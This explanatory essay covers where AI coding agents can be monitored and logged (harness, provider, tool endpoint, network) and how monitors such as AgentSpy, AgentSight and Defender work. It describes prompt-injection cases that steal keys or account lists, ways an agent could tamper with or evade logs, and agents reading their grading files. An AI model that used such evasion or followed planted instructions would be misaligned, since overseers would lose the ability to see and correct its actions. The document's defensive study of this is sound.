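# Where monitoring of AI agents should sit in the system architecture

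## How an AI agent works and where records of it arise

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can use tools, read the results and act again. Agents write and test software, search the web and send messages, sometimes for hours without a person checking each step. An agent may misread its task, or an outsider may steer it by planting text where the agent will read it. Its actions leave records on the machine that runs it, at the company that serves the model, at the services it uses and on the network between them. Different parties control these places, and the records in each cover a different part of what happened. Anyone who wants to oversee agents therefore has to decide where to monitor them and who keeps the records.

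### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file or run a command on its own. A second program, the harness, builds the text that the model receives (the prompt), runs the tools specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that supplies the tools and manages what goes into the prompt.

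*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends a prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which responds again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

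Other harnesses work in much the same way. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) finds that Claude Code, Codex and a third harness, OpenClaw, share a six-phase design. In the last phase, the harness checks the length of the history. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction. The model then works from a summary, so its latest prompt is no longer a full record of the run.

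An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning, actions and results in pursuit of a task, and the transcript is the written record of it. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as R₁ → A₁ → O₁ → R₂ and so on, where R is reasoning, A is an action and O is the observation that comes back. Each action depends on the observations before it, so nobody can list an agent's steps in advance.

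### One request, from the laptop to GitHub

Suppose a developer at a software firm asks a coding agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request. A test is a small program that checks whether other code works as it should, and a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a shared body of code, usually after a colleague has looked at them. The harness runs on the developer's laptop, the model runs on its provider's servers, and the shared code is stored on GitHub, a code-hosting service. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use.

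The harness starts by assembling a prompt that contains much more than the developer typed. In Codex, it includes standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder. The developer and the firm control both the harness and the laptop, and a log kept there can be very detailed. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which presents a framework for auditing agents, attaches a logger to a harness named Pi. The logger stores the complete context before each model call, the exact request sent to the provider, every tool call, and every change to files in the working folder. An ordinary installation records less, though Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine.

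The prompt then travels to the provider in encrypted form, so a device along the route can ordinarily record only which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data passed. Whoever runs the office network controls that record. The firm can also route the traffic through its own gateway, an intermediary that handles the contents in readable form.

The model runs on the provider's servers, where it processes the prompt and produces reasoning and a tool call, such as a call to run the test suite. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider logs the input, output, time, session and account for each call. The reasoning may be fully readable only on the provider's servers. Bolin shows that Codex receives a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block. The harness sends this block back with its next request, and OpenAI's servers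 can decrypt it.

Back on the laptop, the harness runs the tests, perhaps after asking the developer for permission. The tool endpoint is the program that carries out an agent's request. In this step it is a test runner on the same machine, so the developer and the firm also hold its traces (a new process, some opened files, a test report).

The harness appends the test output to the history and sends everything again. The provider has no access to the laptop's disk, but it receives the file contents and command output that the harness passes to the model, because the model needs them to choose its next step. For a request like this one, Anthropic lists a typical order: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. All six steps appear in the provider's traffic, but their side effects may not. If a test contacts another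 server and prints nothing about it, the provider receives no sign of the contact.

Finally, the agent uploads its changes to GitHub and opens the pull request, and GitHub controls the record of this step. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes an entry for its own agent, Copilot, with the type of action, a flag showing that an agent performed it, a session number and the name of the person who started the agent. An agent that runs on a laptop under the developer's own login may leave no such flag. Claude Code adds a line crediting the agent to its commits (the saved sets of changes), but users can turn this off in the settings. GitHub also receives only the finished changes, not the failed attempts. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that the party operating an AI system can usually access all of its outputs, while a tool provider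 sees only those that concern its own service.

### The four observation points

An observation point is a place in the system where someone can record or watch an agent's behaviour. The example has four.

| Observation point | In the example | Who controls it | What it could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client side | The harness and the laptop | The developer and the firm | Prompts, tool calls and results, permission decisions, processes, file changes |
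| Provider | The servers that run the model | The model company | Each request and response, the reasoning, the time, session and account |
| Tool endpoint | GitHub; for the tests, a program on the laptop | GitHub; for the tests, the developer and the firm | The actions that reach it, their time and the account behind them |
| Network | The office network and any gateway | The firm or its network operator | Addresses, times and volumes of data; contents as well at a gateway that can read them |

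*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, sorts logging methods by whether they capture a whole run, a single call to a model or tool, or the messages between components. It also separates logging code inside the agent's own software from methods that intercept traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway or the operating system. These distinctions help in choosing a logging method, but none of the survey's ten criteria concerns who controls the machine, which determines who could lose, alter or withhold the log.

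### Recording, watching and blocking

People use "monitoring" for three activities that can occur separately. Recording stores events for later. Watching means that a person or program reads those events while the agent is still working and can raise an alert. Blocking stops an action before it takes effect, so the blocking component must be in the action's path.

In 2024, Chan and colleagues treated real-time monitoring and activity logging as separate measures, but the same log can serve for both. For example, GitHub has a command that prints the log of a Copilot session, and adding one option makes it stream the log as the agent works.

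Blocking takes several forms. In one of Claude Code's permission modes, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) reviews most actions and stops the risky ones. In another, the harness prompts the user before each file edit or shell command. OpenAI lets customers cut off an agent's workspace from the internet or restrict it to up to 100 named hosts. InfoQ (2025) describes a proxy (a program that relays traffic) between Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code and GitHub. Before attaching the credential that GitHub requires, the proxy runs several checks, including that an upload goes only to the branch (a separate line of changes) meant for that session.

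The agent might instead get rid of the failing test by deleting it. A check on branches would let the upload through because it goes to the right branch. A transcript would contain the deletion, which helps if somebody reads it. A monitor that reads the transcript live could raise an alert before the pull request opens, depending on what it is set to detect, but the alert alone would not stop the agent from opening it.

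### Other arrangements

The laptop example spreads the four points over three parties. Other set-ups put several points into the same hands.

Codex sends its requests to the address in its configuration, and Bolin notes that any server with the same interface will work. That server can be a program running a local model on the developer's own machine. It still receives every prompt and produces every answer, but it belongs to the people who run the harness. Its traffic with the harness need not cross the office network, and no outside company holds a copy. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method for tracing an agent to its owner, because the method depends on searching the provider's logs. If developers instead rent an openly available model from a hosting company, the host acts as the provider, so there is still an outside company whose logs can be searched.

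A home-made agent leaves few traces, even when its model runs on a provider's servers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, tested a short Python script that worked as an agent. The script left two traces, a network connection and a shell (the program that runs typed commands). With a local model, there would be no connection to a provider. However, the study's detector has signatures for seven programs that run models locally, so it may still find such an agent by detecting its model.

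**An agent in the provider's cloud.** Claude Code can also run as a cloud session, by default on machines that Anthropic manages. The provider then hosts the harness, the workspace and the model. Anthropic's *Data usage* states that all outbound traffic from these sessions passes through a security proxy for audit logging, so the provider holds the network record too. In the pull-request example, only GitHub would remain outside the provider's systems. The firm can still open and read the session, but it does so through the provider.

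OpenAI's version can split the client side between OpenAI and the customer. In September 2026, the company began offering the Codex harness as a service that it runs for developers (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). OpenAI's *Architecture* gives three options for where commands run: nowhere, in a sandbox (an isolated workspace) at OpenAI, or on the customer's own machines. Customers who use their own machines can record each command as it arrives and each file the command changes, but the harness that assembled the prompts stays with OpenAI.

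A tool's provider can also host the agent. GitHub, for example, runs the workspace of its Copilot cloud agent and stores the code that the agent changes. According to GitHub, each commit from the agent links to the session log, so a reviewer can go from a changed line to the steps behind it without asking another company.

Even inside one company's cloud, the location of the log is a design choice. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company's engineers first put the log, the harness and the workspace in a single container, an isolated unit of software. When a container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then moved the log outside both the harness and the workspace and kept it there as an append-only record. The harness adds events to the end and does not rewrite earlier ones.

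A main agent can hand the failing test to a subagent, a second agent with its own prompt and history. In Claude Code, only the subagent's final message returns to the parent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves the subagent's transcript in a separate file, and the subagent's messages include an identifier for the tool call that started it. The parent's transcript may therefore contain little more than the news that the tests now pass, while the searching and editing are in the other file. Subagents can start their own subagents, so one request may grow into a tree of agents, and a reader needs the identifiers to reconstruct it.

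Those identifiers exist because the harness started the subagent. In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that there was a lack of methods for determining when one agent had created another, and the problem is still only partly solved. An agent that can run commands could write a script that calls a second provider's model through a different account. The script would appear on the client side as one more process, and the second provider would receive requests that seem to come from an unrelated customer.

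### Where a record arises and who keeps it

Who keeps a record, and for how long, depends on more than where it arises. Claude Code keeps local transcripts on the user's laptop for 30 days by default, and the user can change the period. Under standard commercial terms, Anthropic also keeps its own data from these sessions for 30 days. Some organisations have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider stores no prompts or responses after processing each request. GitHub lets enterprise account owners view the last 180 days of agent activity.

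Session records can also be copied in either direction between a customer's systems and a vendor's. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes transcripts of sessions on users' own machines that the company stores for organisations, for six years by default. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced that enterprises can have their agents' session data sent continuously to a log collector of their choice. A firm that had set up neither kind of copy and looked into its pull request two months later would probably find GitHub's entry for the request but no record of the steps that led to it.

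## What an observation point needs in order to be useful

The agent could hardly have altered GitHub's entry for the pull request, but a manager could learn almost nothing from it about why the agent made the change. Observation points can also fail in other ways, most of which computer security has dealt with for decades. Five standards drawn from that work provide a way to compare the four points.

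| Standard | Definition | A failure in the pull-request example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every action of the kind the point exists to record passes through it, and the agent has no other route to the same effect | The firm logs traffic at its gateway, but a test script connects to a server by another route |
| Independence | Neither the agent nor any program it controls can change the record, delete it or stop the recording | The agent has a shell under the developer's login and can edit the transcript file |
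| Meaning | A reader can work out from the record what an action was for, as well as what happened | The laptop logs the deletion of a test file without the instruction that led to it |
| Attribution | The record ties each action to a particular agent and to the person or organisation it works for | GitHub logs the developer's account, so nobody can tell whether the developer or the agent uploaded the change |
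| Timeliness | An alert reaches a person or program that can still prevent or limit the harm | A reviewer learns in the morning that the agent published a password overnight |

Whether an alert is timely depends on the agent's action as much as on the monitor. Writing the record, noticing a problem in it and acting on the alert must together take less time than the harm takes to occur. A ten-minute delay is fine when the agent opens a bad pull request that waits a day for review, but far too long when it is sending a password to a public server.

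### The reference monitor

The requirements of coverage and independence go back to a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence was to put a barrier around the machine and clear every user for the most secret material on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, objected that a barrier does nothing against a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run their own programs. The defence therefore had to be in the part of the system that controls how programs run.

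The study proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of permitted uses. The list can be a grid in which each row is a user or program, each column is something they might use, and each cell holds the permissions, such as "read" or "write".

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

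1. It must be tamper-proof, because a check that someone can alter protects nothing.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

A commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system, failed all three. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check for most of the operating system's work, including work on a user's behalf. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the reference monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. Anderson also warned against relying on such break-in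 tests, because a system that testers fail to break into may still have flaws.

Anderson's first two requirements correspond to independence and coverage. The third, that the mechanism be small, exists so that people can verify the first two. It is hard to meet when the monitor is a language model that reads transcripts, since nobody can test the model on every transcript it might receive. Simple rules meet it more easily, and *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), an article on testing AI systems without causing harm, gives the example of a network policy that blocks the public internet. The policy works whatever the agent plans, and checking it is easier than judging the plan.

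A reference monitor also meets the standard of timeliness, because it decides before the action happens. It does not meet the remaining two. Anderson's concept assumes that other measures have already identified every user correctly. An agent that runs under a developer's login breaks this assumption, because the agent and the developer then share one row of the grid. The grid also doesn't record what an action means, so permission to write to a test file covers both repairing the test and emptying it.

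### Visibility against isolation

An intrusion detection system is a program that watches a computer for signs of a break-in. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) compares the places where such a program can run. Attackers can evade the program by disguising what they do, or they can attack the program itself. A good view of the machine makes evasion harder, and isolation from the machine makes attack harder. Each of the two main designs of the time gave up one of these protections.

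A detector on the machine can observe the software there in detail, but an intruder who takes over the operating system can switch the detector off or make it give false reports. A detector on the network keeps working after the machine is compromised, but it can observe only the traffic, which an intruder can shape to hide its effect.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum put their detector in a third place, the virtual machine monitor, which is a thin layer of software that lets several simulated computers share one physical machine. From there, the detector can pause a simulated computer and read its entire memory, while programs inside it cannot reach the detector. This isolation depends on how secure the layer itself is. The case for trusting it resembles Anderson's demand for a small mechanism, because engineers had built such layers in about 30,000 lines of code, and they are much simpler than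 an operating system.

From outside, however, the detector gets only raw memory and hardware events. To check whether an intruder has modified the program that accepts remote logins, for example, it first has to find that program's code. The code may be partly in memory and partly on disk, and only the operating system's records show where. The researchers' prototype, Livewire, used knowledge of the operating system's internal structure to turn memory contents into usable information, such as a list of running programs. Security researchers call the distance between low-level events and their meaning the semantic gap.

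Attackers can fool the translation itself. Some leave an important table in place for detectors to inspect while the operating system uses another one. Livewire blocked the most obvious tricks of this kind, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledged that many sensitive structures remained unprotected. They advised treating everything read from the watched machine as "tainted", meaning possibly misleading or even harmful to the detector.

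One Livewire module checked for false reports from the machine it monitored. It requested a list of running programs through the machine's ordinary commands and compared the list with the programs it found in memory. A program in memory but missing from the list was a sign of tampering. The module worked especially well against rootkits, tools that hide an intruder's presence, because all the rootkits in the test could hide running programs.

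### How far the trade-off carries over to agents

A log that the harness keeps on the developer's laptop is detailed but exposed to tampering, like a detector that runs on the machine it watches. The log may be even more exposed than a detector in the 2003 setting, because an intruder usually has to gain privileged access before interfering with a detector. An agent that runs commands under the developer's login can already change any file the developer can, unless the harness or the operating system forbids it.

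The other half of the trade-off, that moving outside means losing the high-level view, is weaker for agents than it was for Garfinkel and Rosenblum. A model provider is outside the laptop, yet it can read the task, the reasoning and the tool results, though not side effects that never appear in them. It therefore helps to distinguish visibility of an agent's purposes from visibility of its effects. The provider can see much of the agent's purposes, and a log kept by the laptop's operating system can capture much of its effects.

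The semantic gap remains wide in the operating system's log, which would show our agent's work as a series of opened files and new processes. A transcript narrows the gap, but the agent wrote much of it, and the rest includes output from a machine that the agent can alter. If the agent writes in its reasoning that it deleted a test because the test was obsolete, that explanation may be wrong. Livewire's comparison suggests checking the transcript against a record of effects that the agent did not write.

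Even an accurate record of a single action may not show why it matters. In an example from Lu, an agent uses its command tool to upload a message to a shared package service. The tool call may be permitted, but the upload opens a channel between agents that are supposed to work separately. Lu would therefore also give the reviewer the agent's task, permissions and earlier steps.

### What established logging guidance recommends

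*Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (Kent and Souppaya, 2006), the main guide to logs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations consider central log servers, so that records do not exist only on the machines that made them. It notes that many rootkits alter logs to remove evidence of themselves, and advises particular caution with logs from a machine that an attacker has broken into. Records can also be lost without tampering, because many logs have a maximum size, such as the 10,000 most recent events, and overwrite old entries or stop recording when they reach it. A program that generates enough events could overwrite the evidence of what it did earlier.

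In the draft revision, *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, Scarfone and Souppaya (2023) ask organisations to decide which events to send from the source to a separate log system, how often to send them, and whether to use a channel apart from ordinary traffic. They also want organisations to protect logs in storage and in transit, and to keep checking that logging works. According to NIST's project page *Log Management* (2021), updated in November 2025, the institute is still working through public comments on the draft.

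Sending an agent's logs off the machine protects only the entries already sent. If the laptop sends its log every hour, the agent has up to an hour to change the latest entries. Sending each entry immediately mostly closes that gap, and a tamper-evident log would let a reader detect later changes. Neither measure would help if the agent falsified an entry at the source.

US federal agencies have newer and stricter rules. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires logs to remain searchable for six months for real-time monitoring and retrievable for a year for investigating suspected break-ins. It also requires accurate timestamps and records that show which identity performed an operation, which data the operation touched and whether it changed anyone's privileges. Its minimum requirements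 do not cover the purpose of a legitimate user's action.

At the memorandum's "Advanced" level, which agencies must eventually reach, a central inventory has to include at least 90% of a system's equipment and software, and usable logs have to exist for at least 90% of what is in the inventory. A system could therefore qualify with logs for only 81% of its equipment and software (0.9 × 0.9). That may be enough to find accidents and careless intruders, but it falls well short of Anderson's "always", because an adversary who knows where the gaps are can operate in the unlogged 19%.

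Guidance written for agents adds less than one might hope. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* uses a software vendor's definition of agent monitoring as the systematic tracking of an agent's behaviour, outputs and impact. It lists difficulties such as gradual changes in a model's performance and refers readers to two NIST documents and a range of commercial tools. It gives no advice on moving logs off the machine or protecting them from the agent.

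### When the agent may act against its overseers

Most logging guidance treats intruders and dishonest insiders as the adversaries, and assumes that a program the organisation installed itself is honest until someone compromises it. AI control, a field of research on using AI systems safely without having to trust them, drops this assumption. Its proposals are designed for the possibility that the monitored program will act against its overseers, even without evidence that any particular agent is hostile. Anderson likewise planned in 1972 for a malicious user who was authorised to use the system.

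The assumption makes two of the standards harder to meet. Independence is harder to maintain because the agent may deliberately try to undermine it, and may be able to read the logging software's manual. Meaning is harder to ensure because an agent that expects a reader could write its reasoning with that reader in mind. If the monitors are AI systems, they need scrutiny too. Lu places agents that help run a test under the same restrictions as the agents being tested, because having a helpful role doesn't prove that an agent is trustworthy.

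For this situation, Lu proposes "silent monitoring", which takes place outside the agent's loop. The monitor collects records of actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way channel. It does not question the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or write its findings anywhere the agent can read. The findings go to a human evaluator and into protected storage. The monitor stays silent because an agent that receives the findings may realise that someone is watching and change its behaviour.

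Lu acknowledges several drawbacks. Detailed recording takes more computing power and storage, and flagging more uncertain events gives reviewers more work. The agent never receives the findings, so they don't directly correct it. It may still work out that it is being monitored, so the barriers around it have to hold even if it changes its behaviour to evade the monitor.

Lu designed this arrangement for evaluations, in which a team tests a system inside a closed environment, and the article does not report a trial of it. It suits everyday use less well because a company with thousands of agents has to keep false alarms and review time down, as Lu notes when comparing the two settings. Monitoring can also go unnoticed by the agent only if it is limited to recording and watching. Once a control blocks a command, the agent receives an error or no result and can draw conclusions from that.

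### Where the standards conflict

Records that capture more of the meaning of an agent's actions can also expose more private data. Kent and Souppaya warned in 2006 that logs can capture passwords and the contents of e-mails, exposing them to the people who review the logs and to anyone who breaks in. Agents make this worse because their transcripts routinely include whole files and command output. If our coding agent opens a settings file containing a database password, the password ends up in the transcript. Copying the transcript to a central server makes the record more independent of the agent, but it also puts the password in one more place.

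The firm could remove sensitive material before storing the transcript. A later reader would lose little if the firm deleted only the password, but deleting all file contents and web pages would remove the text where an outsider's planted instruction would appear. A firm that wants to investigate external steering therefore has to keep some material it would rather not hold, and restrict who can read it. Scarfone and Souppaya suggest deciding in advance how to record access to the logs and how to handle a disclosure of sensitive information.

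Broader coverage can make monitoring less timely, because the more a firm records, the longer it may take to find anything. OMB's memorandum replaced a 2021 rule that had required agencies to keep vast quantities of log data "without clear utility". Most agencies found this neither feasible nor affordable. Much earlier, Kent and Souppaya observed that few organisations read their logs in real time, partly because administrators found the work boring.

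Summaries reduce the volume, but some do not stand up to investigation. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes August 2026 guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to the article, logs condensed into such summaries can be useless in an incident, as can logs that arrive late. Under the guidance, an AI system's output also counts as derived data, and agencies should preserve its link to the original record. For agents, this is a reason to keep the full history when the harness compacts it. A monitor can work from the compacted version for speed, as long as an investigator can go back to the full one.

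A record that is independent of the agent may not show which agent acted. GitHub's record is out of the agent's reach, but the details that would identify the agent may exist only on the laptop, where the agent might be able to change them. It is not always possible to match the two. Kent and Souppaya describe pairs of logs in which one has the network address without the username and the other has the username without the address, so no shared value links them. Inaccurate clocks also make matching harder. In one of their examples, the timestamps put an event 45 seconds before another, when it actually happened two minutes after.

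A separate GitHub account for the agent would ease the conflict, because GitHub's record would distinguish the agent from the developer. The firm would still need to record who started the agent and for what task. CISA (2026) named "accountability gaps" of this kind among the risks of agents when it announced joint guidance with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

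A single step by an agent is often ambiguous. Waiting for the next few steps may make its purpose clear, but it also gives the agent time to do damage. Lu allows evaluators to wait in some cases, such as when an agent has escaped from an inner test environment but remains inside an outer one. They may let it continue so they can learn whether it looks for another way out or recruits a second agent. They must stop it once it could affect real systems or people, because shutting it down may not undo what it has done to someone else's system.

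An agent in everyday use has no such outer environment, so there is less room to wait. Livewire's design suggests a compromise between pausing the machine and reporting events afterward. It paused the machine at once for clear misuse, such as an attempt to write to memory that should never change, and this stopped several backdoors from being installed. Its other checks ran at intervals and could only report what had already happened. For a coding agent, the firm might block uploads to unknown servers immediately and leave a deleted test for a reviewer.

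A firm also has to decide what happens when a monitor that can block traffic crashes. Garfinkel and Rosenblum note that a failed network detector usually lets traffic continue unwatched, since cutting the connection would affect every machine that shares it. Livewire could instead pause the one machine it was watching. If a firm's gateway carries only its agents' traffic, the firm can likewise have the gateway stop all traffic when the monitor fails, leaving some agents idle.

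## Observation on the user's or company's own machines

A firm can record an agent's activity on the developer's laptop both inside the harness and in the operating system beneath it. If a test contacts an outside server, the harness log may contain only the command that started the tests, while the operating system's log can contain the connection. But the developer's request, which explains why the tests ran, is in the harness log.

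### Traces inside the harness

Engineers who run many agents often want a trace as well as a transcript, because a trace shows how long each operation took and which operation led to it. A trace consists of spans. A span represents one operation, with a start time, an end time, a status and some context, as Wang and colleagues explain in describing their auditing engine. Spans in one trace share an identifier, and links from parent to child show which operation started which.

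OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for monitoring data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out what a span for an agent should contain. For the failing test, a harness that followed the conventions would build a trace like this:

1. The developer submits the request, and the harness opens a span called `invoke_agent`. Its fields can include the agent's name and identifier, the model, and an identifier for the conversation.
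2. The harness opens a child span, sends the prompt to the model, and closes the span when the response arrives.
3. If the response contains a tool call, the harness opens another child span, `execute_tool`, and keeps it open while the tool runs.
4. The harness repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model returns its final message. It then closes the outer span, which can also record how many tokens (pieces of text) the model read and wrote.

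Claude Code uses its own span names for a similar structure. According to Anthropic, a subagent's spans nest under the tool call that started it, so the whole chain of delegation appears in one trace. Readers then don't have to match identifiers across separate transcript files.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields recorded for a tool call. Its example column shows an agent deleting the failing test.

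| Field | Status in the conventions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation name | Required | `execute_tool` |
| Error type | Required if the operation failed | None, because the deletion worked |
| Tool name | Recommended | `shell` |
| Call identifier, tool type, tool description | Recommended if available | An identifier, "function", "Runs a command" |
| Arguments | Only if the user opts in | `rm tests/test_login.py` |
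| Result | Only if the user opts in | The command's output |

With the default settings, the trace would show that a shell tool ran and succeeded, but not the command it ran. OpenTelemetry also leaves out prompts and model outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. For production systems where size or sensitivity is a problem, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference in the span. A firm could then let its engineers see the timings while restricting who can open the content.

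The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still changing, so a monitor that depends on particular field names may stop working after an update. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that the conventions moved to their own repository in June and had no official release by late August.

Someone also has to turn the export on. In Claude Code, this means setting an environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start), as Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains. Metrics, log events and traces have separate switches, so a firm that enables only metrics gets counts of tokens and tool decisions but no record of individual actions. Codex exports nothing by default, and its switch is in a configuration file in the user's home folder, according to *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (2026).

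A trace can have gaps even when tracing is enabled. Practitioners writing for CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, advise against making the agent wait while its trace is sent. They collect spans in memory and send them in batches. If the trace store is unreachable, the spans are lost and the agent keeps working. This is reasonable for debugging, but it would let an agent act without a record. For auditing, they log every tool call to a separate append-only record.

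They also have too many sessions to read, so a program checks finished traces and flags loops, high costs and tool errors for a person to review. If an outsider gets an agent to upload one file, the upload might trigger none of these flags, because it costs little and succeeds the first time.

### Recording in the operating system

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A recorder at the kernel level therefore covers both the agent and its scripts, regardless of what the harness logs.

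*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a harness log can leave out. An attacker adds a line to a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a certain kind of task. The line tells the agent to run a script before it reports its results. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then performs the check that the user expects. The transcript contains a single command, which succeeded, while the system calls show a program opening a private key and then connecting to the attacker's server.

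AgentSpy runs an agent in a small virtual machine with its own operating system. It records the system calls of the agent and of every program the agent starts, along with their network traffic. Fixed rules then look for four kinds of event:

- reading passwords or private keys
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's workspace
- running programs from untrusted locations or gaining extra privileges
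- connecting to a host that is not on the task's list

The researchers tested the rules on one case from each of five types of attack: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. They ran Codex five times on each case with the malicious instruction and five times without it. Codex carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18. AgentSpy raised no alerts in the 32 runs where Codex did not carry out the attack.

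All four misses were backdoors in which the script added an attacker's address to the project's settings for Git, the tool that uploads code. No rule applied, because the agent never uploaded anything to that address and editing those settings is normal. Catching these backdoors would take a rule specific to the task, such as an alert for any new address when the task gives no reason to add one.

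The absence of false alerts is encouraging, but it comes from only five tasks. Rules that raise a false alert in one run out of twenty would still have about a one-in-five chance of raising none in 32 runs. A developer's laptop also has more varied activity than a virtual machine built for one task.

System-level records can also reveal problems that don't involve attackers and that checking only the results would miss. Bühler and colleagues ran Codex with three models on 77 ordinary tasks, three times each. All three runs passed the tests in 88 combinations of task and model. Two researchers reviewed the records for these combinations and found activity unrelated to the task in 16. In six cases, all with the same model, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

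AgentSpy's rules do not use the agent's instructions. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to connect system calls to the agent's purpose without changing the harness. They used eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. One probe copies the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where the encryption library has them in readable form. Another records new processes, opened files and connections.

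AgentSight then matches the two streams. It checks whether the process making a system call descends from the agent, whether the call came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether the call contains a file name, address or command from that response. A script that waited a minute before acting would fall outside the time window, though its process would still descend from the agent. Finally, a second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

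In one test, the researchers asked an agent to build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a file listing the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded that the actions were inconsistent with the task. This was one staged attack, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. Bühler and colleagues also warn that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead a language model used as the judge.

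Both teams measured how much their recorders slow an agent down. AgentSight slowed the agent by 0.4% to 4.9% on three tasks, with an average of 2.9% and three runs per setting. Twelve comparisons for AgentSpy, with ten runs on each side, found no significant difference, but runs of the same task varied so much that only a large slowdown would have shown up. The slowdown is probably small enough for everyday use, but these tests don't measure it precisely.

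### Why agents look like intruders

Many companies already use endpoint security products to monitor system events on their computers for signs of a break-in. A coding agent produces many of the same signs. It starts shells, reads stored credentials, downloads software and sometimes opens a tunnel to the internet. It does this under the user's login, often without the user knowing about each step. Before agents, activity the user didn't know about was good evidence that someone else had taken over the machine.

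Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from customers of the security company Intezer, of which about 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI tools. Intezer classified 94.1% of these as noise, meaning legitimate activity that set off a detection rule. Another 5.8% were genuine risks without a break-in, and 0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts, were real attacks. According to Fishbein, none of these attacks came from a customer's own agent, and most were phishing e-mails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

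Some of the false alerts were severe. Installing Claude's desktop app triggered a rule for ransomware. When Codex started a script that looked for a free port on the developer's own machine, the security software reported a possible reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider control of a computer. At one customer, 55% of all the alerts rated "critical" came from a single rule, which a coding agent triggered while setting up its working environment.

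These vendor figures need some caution because Intezer's business is handling alerts and its own staff chose the categories. The figures also cover only activity that triggered an alert, so they would miss a case where an outsider steered an agent into sending a file through an approved service and no rule matched. They support the claim that most alerts about agents are false, but they don't measure how often attackers succeed in steering agents.

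The risky 5.8% included agents running with their permission prompts turned off. One agent copied every password in a Mac's password store to a temporary file so it could read a single login token. No attacker was involved, but for a short time any program that could open the file had access to all the passwords. An analyst who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms from agents could easily dismiss a real alert like this one too.

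The harness log can help here because it contains the task. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company's security team learns from an endpoint alert that Codex did something unusual, then uses the Codex logs to help explain the circumstances. Codex can export user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and the connections that its network proxy allowed or refused. An analyst could use these records to find out whether the developer had asked for the login token.

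### Microsoft Defender

Microsoft has built a similar combination into Defender, its security product for company computers. Defender connects to an agent through hooks, which are points in the harness's loop where an outside program can inspect an action and stop it. Microsoft lists three: when the user submits a prompt, before a tool runs, and after it returns a result. At each point, Defender scans the text for prompt injection, meaning instructions an attacker has planted in material the agent reads.

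In Microsoft's example, a coding agent opens a project's documentation to answer a question. Hidden text on the page contains instructions to read a local settings file, which may contain passwords, and post the contents to an outside address. The page reaches Defender as a tool result. In block mode, Defender stops the action, notifies the user and alerts the security team. In audit mode, it raises the alert but lets the agent continue. Microsoft advises companies to start in audit mode on a few computers and review the alerts for one to two weeks.

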